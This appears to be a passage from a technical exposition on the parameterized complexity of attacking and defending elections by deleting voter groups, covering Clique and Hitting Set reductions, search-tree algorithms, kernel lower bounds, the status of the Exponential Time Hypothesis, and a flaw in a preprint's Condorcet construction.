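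The attacker must also gain nothing by deleting the extra group. An element that is missing from fewer than k sets appears in at least one of any k sets, so one can drop it from the instance before building the election. Every remaining element is missing from at least k sets, so without the extra group w would lead the corresponding rival by at least 2k. With the group, the lead is only 2k − 1, so the group must favor that rival over w, and deleting it would only help w.

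For any other scoring rule, blocks of ballots like those above produce the same leads multiplied by m. For the Condorcet rule, pairs of voters produce margins of 2, and one more voter in the extra group makes the totals odd. Since k_a = k, optimal defence is W[2]-hard in k_a for all these rules.

The Hitting Set election gives the stronger result that optimal defence is NP-complete even when k_a is fixed at 2. In this election, the attacker only has to delete the groups in a rival's set to make that rival catch up with w, so k_a can equal the size of the largest set instead of n − k. If every set has two elements, the sets are the edges of a graph and the guarded groups must form a vertex cover, so the hardness follows from the NP-completeness of Vertex Cover. Optimal defence therefore has no XP algorithm with k_a as the parameter unless P = NP. With k_a = 1, the problem is easy because the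 defender only has to guard every group whose deletion alone would change the result.

### A search tree for two small budgets

When both budgets are small, Dey and colleagues solve the optimal defence problem with a search tree like the one for Vertex Cover. The algorithm never has to list all the successful attacks, which may be extremely numerous. It starts with no guards and repeats these steps.

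1. Run the sorting algorithm on the unguarded groups. If no attack succeeds, stop and answer yes.
2. If k_d guards are already in place, give up on this branch.
3. Otherwise take the successful attack that the sorting algorithm has found. For each group in it, open a branch that adds a guard to that group, and return to step 1.

If every branch fails, the answer is no.

In the five-station example with k_a = k_d = 2, the sorting algorithm first finds the attack on stations 3 and 4. The search then splits into two branches, one with a guard at station 3 and the other with a guard at station 4. In the first branch, the best attack on C's behalf closes station 4 and either station 1 or station 2, which ties A and C. Suppose the algorithm finds the attack on stations 4 and 1. The search next adds a guard at station 4. With both stations 3 and 4 guarded, the sorting algorithm finds no successful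 attack, so the search ends after checking three sets of guards: none, station 3 alone, and stations 3 and 4.

A yes answer is always correct, because the search gives one only when the sorting algorithm finds no successful attack on the unguarded groups. For the converse, suppose that guarding some set D* of at most k_d groups protects the election. The first attack found must include a group from D*, since otherwise it would succeed even with D* guarded. One branch guards that group. Any attack that still succeeds in this branch avoids the guarded groups, so it must include another group from D*. Following these choices guards a new member of D* at every level. After at most k_d levels, the search has either found another defence or guarded all of D*, in which case the sorting algorithm finds no attack.

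Each node has at most k_a branches and the tree has depth at most k_d, so it has at most k_a^k_d leaves. Counting every level, the number of nodes is at most

1 + k_a + k_a² + … + k_a^k_d.

When k_a is at least 2, this is less than twice the number of leaves. The table compares it with the number of ways to place k_d guards at 100 stations, all of which a brute-force search might have to check.

| k_a | k_d | Most nodes in the tree | Ways to place the guards |
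|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 4,950 |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 161,700 |
| 10 | 3 | 1,111 | 161,700 |
| 5 | 5 | 3,906 | 75,287,520 |
| 3 | 10 | 88,573 | 1.7 × 10¹³ |
| 10 | 10 | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10¹³ |

With 1,000 stations and three guards, brute force would have to check about 166 million placements, while the limits on the size of the tree would stay the same. Each node requires one run of the sorting algorithm, or roughly 90,000 comparisons with ten candidates. For k_a = 10 and k_d = 3, the search takes about 100 million comparisons, or a tenth of a second at a billion comparisons per second.

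The defender's budget matters more than the attacker's because it is the exponent in the limit on tree size. With an attacker budget of 10 and a defender budget of 3, the tree has at most 1,111 nodes. Swapping the budgets raises that limit to 88,573. If both budgets are 10, a full tree for the same 1,000 stations would take about 12 days. Bui and colleagues point out that a fixed-parameter algorithm can be useless in practice at moderate parameter values, and give the example of one that takes 2^k · n³ steps when k is 100.

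The size of the tree is also why both budgets have to be small. With k_a = 2, the tree has up to 2^k_d leaves, like the search tree for Vertex Cover, so searching it is impractical when k_d is large. With k_a = 1, each node has at most one branch, so the tree is a path.

### Why preprocessing is unlikely to shrink every instance

Optimal defence is fixed-parameter tractable in k_a and k_d together, so it has a kernel. Dey and colleagues use Hitting Set again to show that a polynomial kernel is unlikely.

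The parameter for Hitting Set is now the solution size k together with the number of elements in the universe. Even a small universe allows a very long instance, because 20 elements have more than a million subsets. Removing duplicate sets gives a kernel of exponential size. Dom, Lokshtanov and Saurabh prove in *Kernelization Lower Bounds through Colors and IDs* that the problem has no polynomial kernel unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level. This hierarchy extends NP and Σ₂ᵖ to problems with more alternations of "there is" and "for every", and complexity theorists consider such a collapse unlikely. *Kernels for Below-Upper-Bound Parameterizations of the Hitting Set and Directed Dominating Set* (2010) gives the same result, assuming coNP is not contained in NP/poly.

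The proof combines many Hitting Set instances into one. Suppose there are 2^ℓ instances over the same universe of d elements, all with solution size k. One can assume that ℓ is at most d, because with more than 2^d instances, trying all 2^d subsets on each would take only polynomial time in the total input length. Dom and colleagues number the instances in binary and add two new elements, aᵢ and bᵢ, for each of the ℓ digits. They colour the elements and require a solution to contain exactly one element of each colour. Each new pair has its own colour, so a solution contains exactly one of aᵢ and bᵢ.

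Every set from an instance also receives aᵢ if the i-th digit of the instance's number is 1, and bᵢ if it is 0. For example, with four instances, the sets of instance 10 receive a₁ and b₂. If a solution picks b₁ and a₂, these elements hit none of the sets of instance 10. They hit every set of the other three instances, because those instances' numbers differ from 10 in at least one digit. The solution's k other elements must therefore solve instance 10. Whichever new elements a solution picks, exactly one instance remains to be solved, so the combined instance has a solution exactly when at least one of the original instances does.

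The combined instance has a universe of at most 3d elements but can encode up to 2^d separate instances. A polynomial kernel would have to compress all of them to a length bounded by a power of d, which for large d is far less than one bit per instance, while preserving whether any of them has a solution. Dom and colleagues rely on earlier theorems by Bodlaender and colleagues and by Fortnow and Santhanam, which show that such compression would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. They then turn the coloured problem into ordinary Hitting Set by adding each colour class as a further set to be hit.

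The reduction by Yin and colleagues carries this result over to elections. It turns a universe of n elements into n voter groups with k_d = k and k_a = n − k, so the two budgets add up to n. If optimal defence had a polynomial kernel, one could translate a Hitting Set instance into an election, shrink the election, and translate it back, which would give a polynomial kernel for Hitting Set. Translating back is possible because these elections have a single original winner, which puts their defence problem in NP, and every problem in NP reduces to Hitting Set.

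These elections have only k_a + k_d voter groups. The obstacle to compressing the elections is the list of rivals, which can contain one rival for almost every subset of the groups. The argument therefore does not rule out effective preprocessing for elections with few candidates.

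## The attacker moves first under scoring rules

In the five-station example, closing three stations is enough to unseat A even if the authorities can reopen one. The attacker closes stations 1, 3 and 4, where A leads C by 5, 30 and 30 votes. If the authorities reopen station 3 or 4, the two stations still closed account for A's entire 35-vote lead over C, so A and C tie. If they reopen station 1 or nothing, C wins outright. Closing two stations would fail because the authorities could reopen one, and no single closure is enough to unseat A.

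An instance of optimal attack consists of a set N of voter groups and the budgets k_a and k_d. Write r(S) for the set of winners when only the groups in S vote. The answer is yes if

there is a set I of at most k_a groups such that, for every set R of at most k_d groups, r(N \ (I \ R)) ≠ r(N).

Here I is the attack, R is the set of groups the defender restores, and I \ R contains the groups that stay deleted. In the same notation, the answer to optimal defence is yes if

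there is a set D of at most k_d groups such that, for every set X of at most k_a groups outside D, r(N \ X) = r(N).

Both definitions have "there is" followed by "for every", but the players move in the opposite order. In optimal defence, the attacker moves second and only has to bring one rival level with the winner w, so the sorting algorithm finds the best reply. In optimal attack, the defender moves second and has to keep w ahead of every rival with a single small set of restorations, which is difficult in the same way as electing a chosen candidate by deleting groups.

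If k_d is at least k_a, the defender can restore every deleted group, so every attack fails. The attacker also has to choose how many groups to delete, since using the whole budget can be a mistake. In the five-station example, an attacker who also closed station 5, where C is 35 votes ahead, would leave only station 2 open. A wins there, so the authorities would not have to reopen anything.

Committing first never helps the attacker. If guarding a set D in advance protects the election, a defender who moves second can get the same result by restoring whichever members of D the attacker has deleted. So if an attack succeeds against every restoration, no advance defence with the same budgets would have protected the election. Planning such an attack is still computationally harder than planning the defence.

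### A different rival for each reply

The attacker can still find some attacks by sorting. For a single rival c, the attacker deletes the k_a groups where w's lead over c is largest, skipping any where w does not lead. The defender's best reply against c is to restore the k_d deleted groups with the largest leads. So c catches up whatever the defender does if the positive leads ranked from k_d + 1 to k_a add up to at least w's total lead over c. In the five-station example, the second and third largest leads over C are 30 and 5, which add up to exactly 35.

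An attack can also succeed when no rival passes this test, because different rivals may catch up after different restorations. In *A Parameterized Perspective on Protecting Elections*, Dey and colleagues build their hardness proof on this possibility. They reduce from Clique and turn the graph into an election as follows.

- Each vertex becomes a voter group.
- Each edge becomes a rival of w.
- One extra group adjusts the totals.
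- The budgets are k_a = k and k_d = k − 2, for k of at least 2.

In the group of a vertex v, w leads by 2 over every rival whose edge touches v and ties with all the others. In the extra group, every rival leads w by 1. As long as the extra group votes, w's lead over an edge's rival is

2 × (number of the edge's two endpoint groups still present) − 1.

For each edge, the lead is 3 if both endpoint groups are present, 1 if only one is present, and −1 if neither is. To make a lead negative, the attacker therefore has to keep both endpoint groups of some edge deleted.

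In this example, the graph has vertices 1, 2, 3 and 4 and edges 12, 13, 23 and 34, so vertices 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle. With k = 3, the attacker can delete three groups and the defender can restore one. The following plurality votes give the required leads.

| Group | w | Rival 12 | Rival 13 | Rival 23 | Rival 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Vertex 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
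| Vertex 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vertex 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Extra | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose the attacker deletes the groups of the triangle, {1, 2, 3}. The defender can restore any one of them or do nothing.

| Restored | w | Rival 12 | Rival 13 | Rival 23 | Rival 34 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 12, 13 and 23 tie |
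| Group 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 23 wins |
| Group 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 13 wins |
| Group 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 12 wins |

The attack succeeds, and each restoration elects a different rival. The single-rival test does not detect this attack. For example, w's three largest leads over rival 12 are 2, 2 and 0. The second and third add up to 2, which is less than w's total lead of 3.

If the attacker deletes {1, 3, 4} instead, the defender can save the election by restoring group 3, since w then has 4 votes and no rival has more than 3. Only groups 1 and 4 stay deleted, and no edge joins vertices 1 and 4, so no rival has lost both endpoint groups. If the defender restores group 1 instead, rival 34 wins by 5 votes to 4, and restoring group 4 lets rival 13 win by the same score.

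### Why the reduction is correct

The proof has to show that a successful attack exists exactly when the graph contains a clique of size k.

Suppose first that the graph has a clique of k vertices. The attacker deletes the k groups that correspond to those vertices. The defender can restore at most k − 2 of them, so at least two stay deleted. Their vertices are both in the clique, so an edge joins them, and the rival for that edge now leads w by one point. So w loses, whichever groups the defender restores.

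For the other direction, suppose that some attack succeeds. It must consist of exactly k vertex groups. If it contained at most k − 1 vertex groups, with or without the extra group, the defender could restore all but one of those vertex groups, so every edge would have at least one endpoint group present. Then w would lead every rival by at least 1 with the extra group in place, and by at least 2 without it.

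The k attacked vertices must also form a clique. If two of them, u and v, were not adjacent, the defender could restore the other k − 2 groups. Only the groups for u and v would stay deleted, so every edge would still have a group present for at least one endpoint, and w would win. A successful attack therefore gives a clique of size k, which completes the proof.

The extra group has to be handled this carefully because a tie counts as a change of outcome. If the extra group and both endpoint groups of an edge stayed deleted, w would tie with that edge's rival. That would require three deletions to survive the defender's reply, but at most two can survive if the defender uses the whole budget.

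### Other scoring rules

Under plurality, one can write down any table of votes directly. For an arbitrary scoring rule, Dey and colleagues again use blocks of m ballots, where m is the number of candidates. Each block is a cycle of rankings with one swap, which moves exactly one point from candidate x to candidate y.

With four candidates, the cycle is xyzw, yzwx, zwxy and wxyz. The swap has to be at the last position where the score vector drops, so the ballot to change depends on the scoring rule.

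| Rule | Score vector | Ballot before and after the swap | x | y | z | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | (1, 0, 0, 0) | xyzw → yxzw | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Veto | (1, 1, 1, 0) | zwxy → zwyx | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Borda | (3, 2, 1, 0) | zwxy → zwyx | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

Constructions often start from a tied cycle. *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (2026) uses one to build elections with a large margin of victory, by moving a candidate from last place to first on some ballots. This pushes every other candidate down one position, and they can lose different numbers of points. Swapping two adjacent candidates changes only their two scores, so one can set w's lead over each rival without affecting the others.

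In the Clique election, m is the number of edges plus one. To put an edge's rival behind in a vertex group, the construction adds 2(m − 1) blocks, each moving one point from that rival to another candidate, so that every other candidate gains 2 points. The rival loses 2(m − 1) points, so w's lead over it is 2m. In the extra group, m − 1 blocks each move one point from w to a different rival, which leaves w exactly m points behind every rival. The possible leads become 3m, m and −m, and the proof works as before.

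In the example, m is 5 and the leads are 15, 5 and −5. The groups for vertices 1 and 2 have 80 ballots each, the group for vertex 3 has 120, the group for vertex 4 has 40, and the extra group has 20. In general, the number of ballots grows only polynomially with the size of the graph, so the reduction runs in polynomial time even if it lists every ballot separately.

### What the reduction implies

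Both budgets depend only on k, so this is a parameterized reduction from Clique, which is W[1]-complete. Optimal attack is therefore W[1]-hard for every scoring rule when parameterized by k_a and k_d together, or by either budget alone. The reduction also takes polynomial time, so the problem is NP-hard. Dey and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the Condorcet rule, with head-to-head margins in place of points.

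In the Clique election, an attacker who moves first has to solve Clique. Optimal defence, where the defender posts guards first, is a different problem on the same election. If the attacker can delete at least two groups, they need only an edge with no guard at either endpoint, so the defence works exactly when the guarded vertices touch every edge. Finding the guards is therefore Vertex Cover, which is fixed-parameter tractable.

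The search tree for optimal defence works because every successful attack narrows the choice of the next guard to at most k_a groups. A failed attack does not narrow the attacker's search in the same way, because the defender's reply rules out only that combination of groups, and a better attack may need any of the thousands of other groups in the election.

Because optimal attack is W[1]-hard, preprocessing is also more limited than for optimal defence, which has a kernel but probably not a polynomial one. Dey and colleagues also list optimal attack as having no polynomial kernel under the usual assumptions, but their W[1]-hardness theorem implies that it has no kernel of any size in the two budgets unless FPT = W[1]. Any kernel, even one of exponential size, would give an FPT algorithm, because one could shrink the instance and then solve it by brute force.

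### How close brute force comes to the best possible

Brute force tries every attack on at most k_a groups and every reply to each. With n groups, there are about n^k_a attacks, of which C(n, k_a) use the whole budget, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The defender has C(k_a, k_d) replies that use the whole budget. In general, brute force must also check smaller replies, because restoring a group may help a rival, but an attack on k_a groups has at most 2^k_a replies in total.

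The number of possible defender replies depends only on the budgets, so it stays small when they are small. In the Clique election, restoring vertex groups never hurts w, so only replies that use the full budget need checking. There are C(k, k − 2) of these, one for each pair of attacked vertices that can stay deleted, which gives 45 when k = 10. Almost all the computation comes from the number of possible attacks. With 100 vertex groups, there are 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to attack ten of them, and checking all 45 replies to each takes about nine days at a billion recounts per second. With 1,000 vertex groups, it takes about 376 million years. The search tree for optimal defence with the same budgets, k_a = 10 and k_d = 8, has at most 111 million nodes for either number of groups.

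W[1]-hardness does not rule out every useful improvement on this. An algorithm that took n^√k steps would not be FPT, but with k = 100 it would reduce the exponent from 100 to 10. Ruling it out requires a bound of the form "no algorithm takes f(k) · n^o(k) steps", where o(k) is any function that eventually falls below every fixed fraction of k.

Until October 2026, researchers derived this bound from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH asserts that there is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(cn) steps, even up to a factor polynomial in the formula's length. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true when each of its clauses offers at most three alternatives. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. ETH allows algorithms with a smaller constant in the exponent, but would rule out any whose exponent grows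 more slowly than n.

*Counting Small Induced Subgraphs with Edge-monotone Properties* (2023) gives a short proof that connects the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) to Clique. The proof uses the problem of colouring a graph with three colours so that neighbours differ. 3-SAT reduces to this problem with only a linear increase in size.

1. Split the n vertices of the graph into k parts of about n/k vertices each.
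2. List all the proper colourings of each part, of which there are at most about 3^(n/k), and make each of them a vertex of a new graph.
3. Connect two colourings of different parts if they are compatible, meaning that no edge between the parts has the same colour at both ends.

A clique of size k in the new graph contains one colouring of each part, and these colourings are all compatible, so together they form a proper colouring of the original graph. With 60 vertices and k = 10, each part has six vertices and at most 729 colourings, so the new graph has at most 7,290 vertices. If an algorithm could find cliques of size k among N vertices in N^(αk) steps, colouring an n-vertex graph would take roughly 3^(αn) steps. An algorithm for Clique whose exponent is o(k) would make α arbitrarily small, and ETH would fail.

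The reduction from Clique to optimal attack preserves this bound because its budgets are linear in k. The election's length is at most polynomial in the number of vertices, so an algorithm for optimal attack with exponent o(k_a) would solve Clique with exponent o(k). If the reduction had needed k_a = k², an algorithm with exponent √k_a would solve Clique with exponent k, which brute force already achieves, so it would not contradict the bound.

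ETH is false, however. OpenAI published a refutation on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic followed with *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a result that an internal Claude model found and that has a formal version in the proof language Lean. Both algorithms even count the satisfying assignments. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report, they do so in

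2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

steps, up to a polynomial factor in the length of the formula. The exponent grows more slowly than n, but only slightly. The saving is also far outside the range of real inputs. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

The refutation removes a premise of the argument for the Clique bound, but the bound may still be true. Lance Fortnow makes the same point about all the consequences of ETH in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity from the same week. Nobody has turned the new algorithms into one that finds cliques in f(k) · n^o(k) steps.

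The k × k Clique Hypothesis can take the place of ETH here. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, describes this proposal by Szeider, which concerns graphs whose vertices form a q × q grid. The task is to find a clique with one vertex from each row. There are q^q = 2^(q log q) ways to pick the vertices, and the hypothesis is that no algorithm solves the task in 2^o(q log q) steps.

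This implies the old bound for Clique, by an argument like the one for colouring. The argument combines the rows into b bundles and turns each choice of vertices within a bundle into a single vertex of a new graph. A clique of size b in the new graph gives a solution to the original problem. The new graph has about b · q^(q/b) vertices, so an algorithm for Clique with an exponent of o(b) would solve the grid problem in 2^o(q log q) steps, if b grows slowly enough with q to keep the factor f(b) small.

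Under this hypothesis, brute force is again the best possible algorithm for optimal attack, up to a constant factor in the exponent. The hypothesis has less support than ETH once seemed to have, because researchers had tried for decades to beat exponential time for 3-SAT, while Szeider proposed the grid version only after ETH was refuted. Molter explains that the obvious formulas for the grid problem have too many variables, or clauses that are too long, for the new algorithms to refute the hypothesis. The older Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Brunner and colleagues recommend as the general replacement for ETH, is too coarse for this purpose because it does not account for logarithmic factors in an exponent.

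For Clique, the exponent can be reduced by a constant factor. Abboud, Bringmann and colleagues cite a 1985 method that finds cliques of size k in a graph with n vertices in about n^(0.79k) steps. With 1,000 vertices and k = 10, that is about 5 × 10²³ steps, compared with 10³⁰ for n^k. The method relies on the structure of graphs and does not automatically speed up the search for an attack on an arbitrary election.

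The W[1]-hardness of optimal attack is proved by a reduction that does not assume ETH, and it rules out an FPT algorithm as long as FPT ≠ W[1]. ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1] and had been one reason for believing it, but that reason is gone. Molter treats FPT ≠ W[1] as the standard assumption of the field, comparable to P ≠ NP, and notes that the k × k Clique Hypothesis also implies it.

### When only the defender's budget is small

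In the Clique election k_d is k − 2, so optimal attack is already W[1]-hard with k_d as the only parameter. Dey and colleagues prove hardness for this case separately, using the Hitting Set elections from the proof for optimal defence. In these elections, w leads each set's rival by one vote in the groups for that set's elements and ties with that rival in the rest of the n groups.

The budgets have to change when the attacker moves first. With the budgets from optimal defence, k_d = k and k_a = n − k, the defender could restore k of the deleted groups, so too few would stay deleted.

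With the universe {1, 2, 3}, the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, and k = 1, no single element hits all three sets, so no single guard can protect the election against two deletions. But if the attacker must commit first with k_a = 2 and k_d = 1, only one group stays deleted. The other two groups include an element of every set, so w still wins and the attack fails.

Setting k_a = n repairs the transfer. No group puts w behind any rival, so the attacker loses nothing by deleting every group. The defender restores up to k groups, and only those groups vote. If they form a hitting set, w leads every rival; otherwise, w ties with the rival of each set they miss. In the example, the attacker deletes all three groups, and restoring any one of them leaves w tied with the rival whose set does not contain that group's element. Restoring group 2, for instance, leaves w tied with the rival {1, 3}.

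With these budgets, an attack succeeds exactly when there is no hitting set of size k. The attacker's best move is obvious, but it is hard to determine whether the defender has a good enough reply. In the Clique elections, the hard part is finding a successful attack, since it is easy to check whether a given attack succeeds.

The reduction turns a yes answer for Hitting Set into a no answer for optimal attack. Dey and colleagues state the result as W[2]-hardness in k_d, but this reduction strictly gives co-W[2]-hardness. The class co-W[2] contains the problems that are in W[2] when their yes and no answers are swapped, just as coNP relates to NP. Showing W[2]-hardness requires a reduction that preserves the answer, so this one does not establish it by itself.

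The two results have the same implication for fast algorithms, because an FPT algorithm always stops with a yes or a no, which can be reversed in one more step. An FPT algorithm for optimal attack with parameter k_d would therefore also solve Hitting Set, and FPT would equal W[2]. In elections with only three candidates, the same reversal leads to coNP-hardness.

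## The attacker moves first under the Condorcet rule

The blocks of ballots in the previous section move points between candidates without controlling who beats whom head to head. For example, every scoring rule gives four candidates equal totals on the rotations xyzw, yzwx, zwxy and wxyz, yet x beats y, y beats z, z beats w and w beats x, each by 3 votes to 1. Swapping x and y on one ballot moves a single point and leaves w losing to z. An election built from such blocks would contain many head-to-head defeats unrelated to the graph, so the Condorcet rule needs a different construction.

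The winner w must now beat every rival head to head. If w ties with even one of them, all candidates become winners, so the attacker only has to reduce one of w's margins to zero.

### Building any set of margins

McGarvey's *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (1953) showed that majority voting can produce any pattern of head-to-head results, even though each voter has a consistent ranking. The method uses the same pairs of ballots as the Condorcet elections for optimal defence. Each pair raises one margin by 2 and leaves the others unchanged. For example, *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) gives the ballots abcd and dcab to put a ahead of b among four candidates.

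Repeating this for each pair of candidates can produce any table of even margins. Suppose a should beat b by 4, b should beat c by 2, and c should beat a by 2. The first margin takes two copies each of abc and cab, the second takes one each of bca and abc, and the third takes one each of cab and bca. These eight voters produce the required margins, and no candidate beats both of the others.

The margins in an election are either all odd or all even. If s of N voters prefer y to x, then x's margin over y is N − 2s, which is odd exactly when N is odd. To produce given odd margins, Hemaspaandra, Lavaee and Menton (2012), in *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting Are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control*, start with one arbitrary ballot, which makes every margin 1 or −1, and then add pairs of ballots to correct the margins. In the three-candidate example, margins of 3, 1 and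 1 take five voters: abc twice, cab twice and bca once. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) credits Debord with the general theorem that equal parity is the only restriction on the margins. Since a tie is a margin of zero, which is even, every margin must be even if any two candidates tie.

A margin of 2x takes 2x ballots, so the method runs in polynomial time as long as the margins are small. It remains a standard tool for hardness proofs. For example, *Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete* (2026) doubles every margin in a list to make them all even, then uses the method to construct an election with those margins.

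### From a graph to a Condorcet election

The reduction again starts from Clique, with a voter group for each vertex, a rival of w for each edge, and budgets k_a = k and k_d = k − 2, for k of at least 2. In the group of a vertex v, w beats every rival whose edge touches v by 2 votes and ties with all the other rivals. The rivals tie with one another in every group. So w's margin over an edge's rival is

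2 × (number of the edge's two endpoint groups still present).

The margin is 4 in the full election, 2 after the deletion of one endpoint group, and 0 after the deletion of both.

A single pair of ballots is enough for all the edges at a vertex v, whereas McGarvey's method would add a separate pair for each edge. The first voter ranks w at the top, then the rivals whose edges touch v, then the remaining rivals. The second voter ranks the remaining rivals in reverse order, then w, then the rivals whose edges touch v, also in reverse order. The two voters agree only that w is better than the rivals whose edges touch v. For the graph from the previous section, with edges 12, 13, 23 and 34, the election has eight voters.

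| Group | First voter | Second voter | Rivals that w beats by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex 1 | w, 12, 13, 23, 34 | 34, 23, w, 13, 12 | 12, 13 |
| Vertex 2 | w, 12, 23, 13, 34 | 34, 13, w, 23, 12 | 12, 23 |
| Vertex 3 | w, 13, 23, 34, 12 | 12, w, 34, 23, 13 | 13, 23, 34 |
| Vertex 4 | w, 34, 12, 13, 23 | 23, 13, 12, w, 34 | 34 |

With k = 3, the attacker can delete three groups and the defender can restore one. Suppose the attacker deletes the groups of the triangle, {1, 2, 3}. The next table gives w's margins after each possible reply by the defender.

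| Restored | Over 12 | Over 13 | Over 23 | Over 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Group 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Group 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Every row contains a zero, so the attack succeeds. If the attacker deletes {1, 3, 4} instead, the defender restores group 3. Groups 2 and 3 then vote, and w beats the four rivals by 2, 2, 4 and 2.

### Both directions of the proof

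The proof is similar to the one for scoring rules but doesn't need an extra group. If the attacker deletes the groups corresponding to the vertices of a clique of size k, at least two of those groups stay deleted whatever the defender does, and w ties with the rival corresponding to the edge between those two vertices.

Against any other attack, the defender can restore groups so that what stays deleted is either one group or the groups of two non-adjacent vertices. Every edge then has at least one endpoint whose group is present, so w beats every rival by at least 2.

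This proves that optimal attack is W[1]-hard for the Condorcet rule with k_a and k_d together as the parameter. The budgets are the same as under scoring rules, so the same bound on improving on brute force applies. The proof uses groups of two voters, so the difficulty does not depend on large polling stations or complicated local results.

The Hitting Set argument from the previous section also applies here when the defender's budget is the only parameter, with head-to-head margins of 2 replacing the one-vote leads.

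A successful attack in the Clique election never makes a rival the sole winner. No group gives a rival a positive margin over w, so no rival can beat w, and a successful attack always results in all candidates winning, including w. If the authorities then broke the tie in favour of w, the attacker would gain nothing. Under the convention that leaves the winning set empty instead, no candidate wins.

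### The extra group in the preprint

The 2019 preprint of *A Parameterized Perspective on Protecting Elections* includes one more group, H, which makes the printed reduction incorrect. Every edge candidate beats w by 2 in H, so w's margin over each edge candidate starts at 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 and falls to 0 when the attacker deletes either endpoint group. The attacker no longer needs an edge whose endpoints are both gone.

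A path with vertices 1, 2 and 3 and edges 12 and 23 is a counterexample for k = 3. It contains no triangle, so the answer to optimal attack should be no. But if the attacker deletes groups 1 and 2, the defender can restore only one of them, and w ties with rival 12 either way. The same attack works for any graph where at least k − 1 vertices touch an edge. The attacker deletes the groups of k − 1 such vertices, at least one group stays deleted, and w ties with a rival. The printed election therefore has a successful attack for almost every graph, whether or not the graph contains a clique.

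Leaving H out repairs the proof. The preprint's argument relies on w's margin being 0 once both endpoint groups are deleted, which is true only without H. Another repair is to reduce H to a single voter who ranks w last. The margins with H present are then 3, 1 and −1, as in the elections for scoring rules, and the proof must likewise account for deletion of the extra group. The elections for scoring rules don't need their extra group either, because a tie in points also changes the winning set.

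The error affects the construction but not the theorem. In the version published at IJCAI 2019, Dey and colleagues state the theorem for scoring rules and the Condorcet rule without mentioning H, and they refer readers to the preprint for the omitted proofs. Earlier proofs about Condorcet elections had also needed repair. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) supplied new proofs for several control problems from the 1992 paper by Bartholdi and colleagues, because the original proofs did not fit that paper's own model of elections.

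### Other rules that elect a Condorcet winner

Many voting rules elect the Condorcet winner when there is one and differ in what they do otherwise. Dey and colleagues consider only one of these, the Condorcet rule itself. A later paper with budgets for both sides, *A Parameterized Perspective on Attacking and Defending Elections* (2020), covers only plurality.

One direction of the Clique proof applies to all these rules. If the attacked vertices do not form a clique of size k, the defender can make w the Condorcet winner again, and they all then elect w. The other direction does not automatically carry over, because a successful attack on the Condorcet rule leaves w tied with one or more rivals, and another rule may still elect w alone.

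Four rules illustrate the difference.

- Maximin gives each candidate a score equal to that candidate's worst head-to-head margin, and the highest score wins.
- Copeland gives one point for each head-to-head victory and α points for each tie, where α is a fixed number from 0 to 1.
- The Schulze rule compares chains of head-to-head results. The strength of a chain is its smallest margin, and a candidate wins if their strongest chain to each opponent is at least as strong as the opponent's strongest chain back.
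- Ranked pairs fixes head-to-head results from the largest margin to the smallest, skips any that contradict earlier ones, and breaks ties by a rule chosen in advance.

Suppose the attacker deletes the triangle's groups and the defender restores group 3. Then groups 3 and 4 vote, and w ties with rival 12 and beats the other three rivals.

| Rule | Winners |
|---|---|
| Condorcet | All five candidates |
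| Maximin | w and rival 12 |
| Schulze | w and rival 12 |
| Copeland with α = 1 | w and rival 12 |
| Copeland with α = ½ | w |
| Ranked pairs, with ties broken in favour of w | w |

The proof also works for maximin, with the same election. When w ties with a rival, w's worst margin is 0. That rival ties with w and with every other rival, so its worst margin is also 0, and the two share the victory. The Schulze rule gives the same result, because the strongest chains between w and a tied rival have strength 0 in both directions, and no other rival has a stronger chain to the tied one. Optimal attack is therefore also W[1]-hard in both budgets under maximin and Schulze.

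Under Copeland with α below 1, the attack on the triangle fails. With α = ½, w wins three contests and ties one, for 3.5 points, while rival 12 ties four, for 2 points. In general, w remains the sole winner of this election unless it ties with every rival.

The reduction also works for Copeland if the margins are changed so that every rival starts exactly one point behind w, because a tie with w then levels their scores. Let M be the number of edges. One can assume that M is odd and k is at least 3, since adding a separate edge with two new vertices changes the parity without creating a clique of size k. In every vertex group, w's margins over the rivals stay the same, but the rivals are arranged in a circle so that each beats the next (M − 1)/2 by 2. The construction also adds (M − 1)/2 new candidates who beat w by 2, lose to every rival by 2 and tie with one another.

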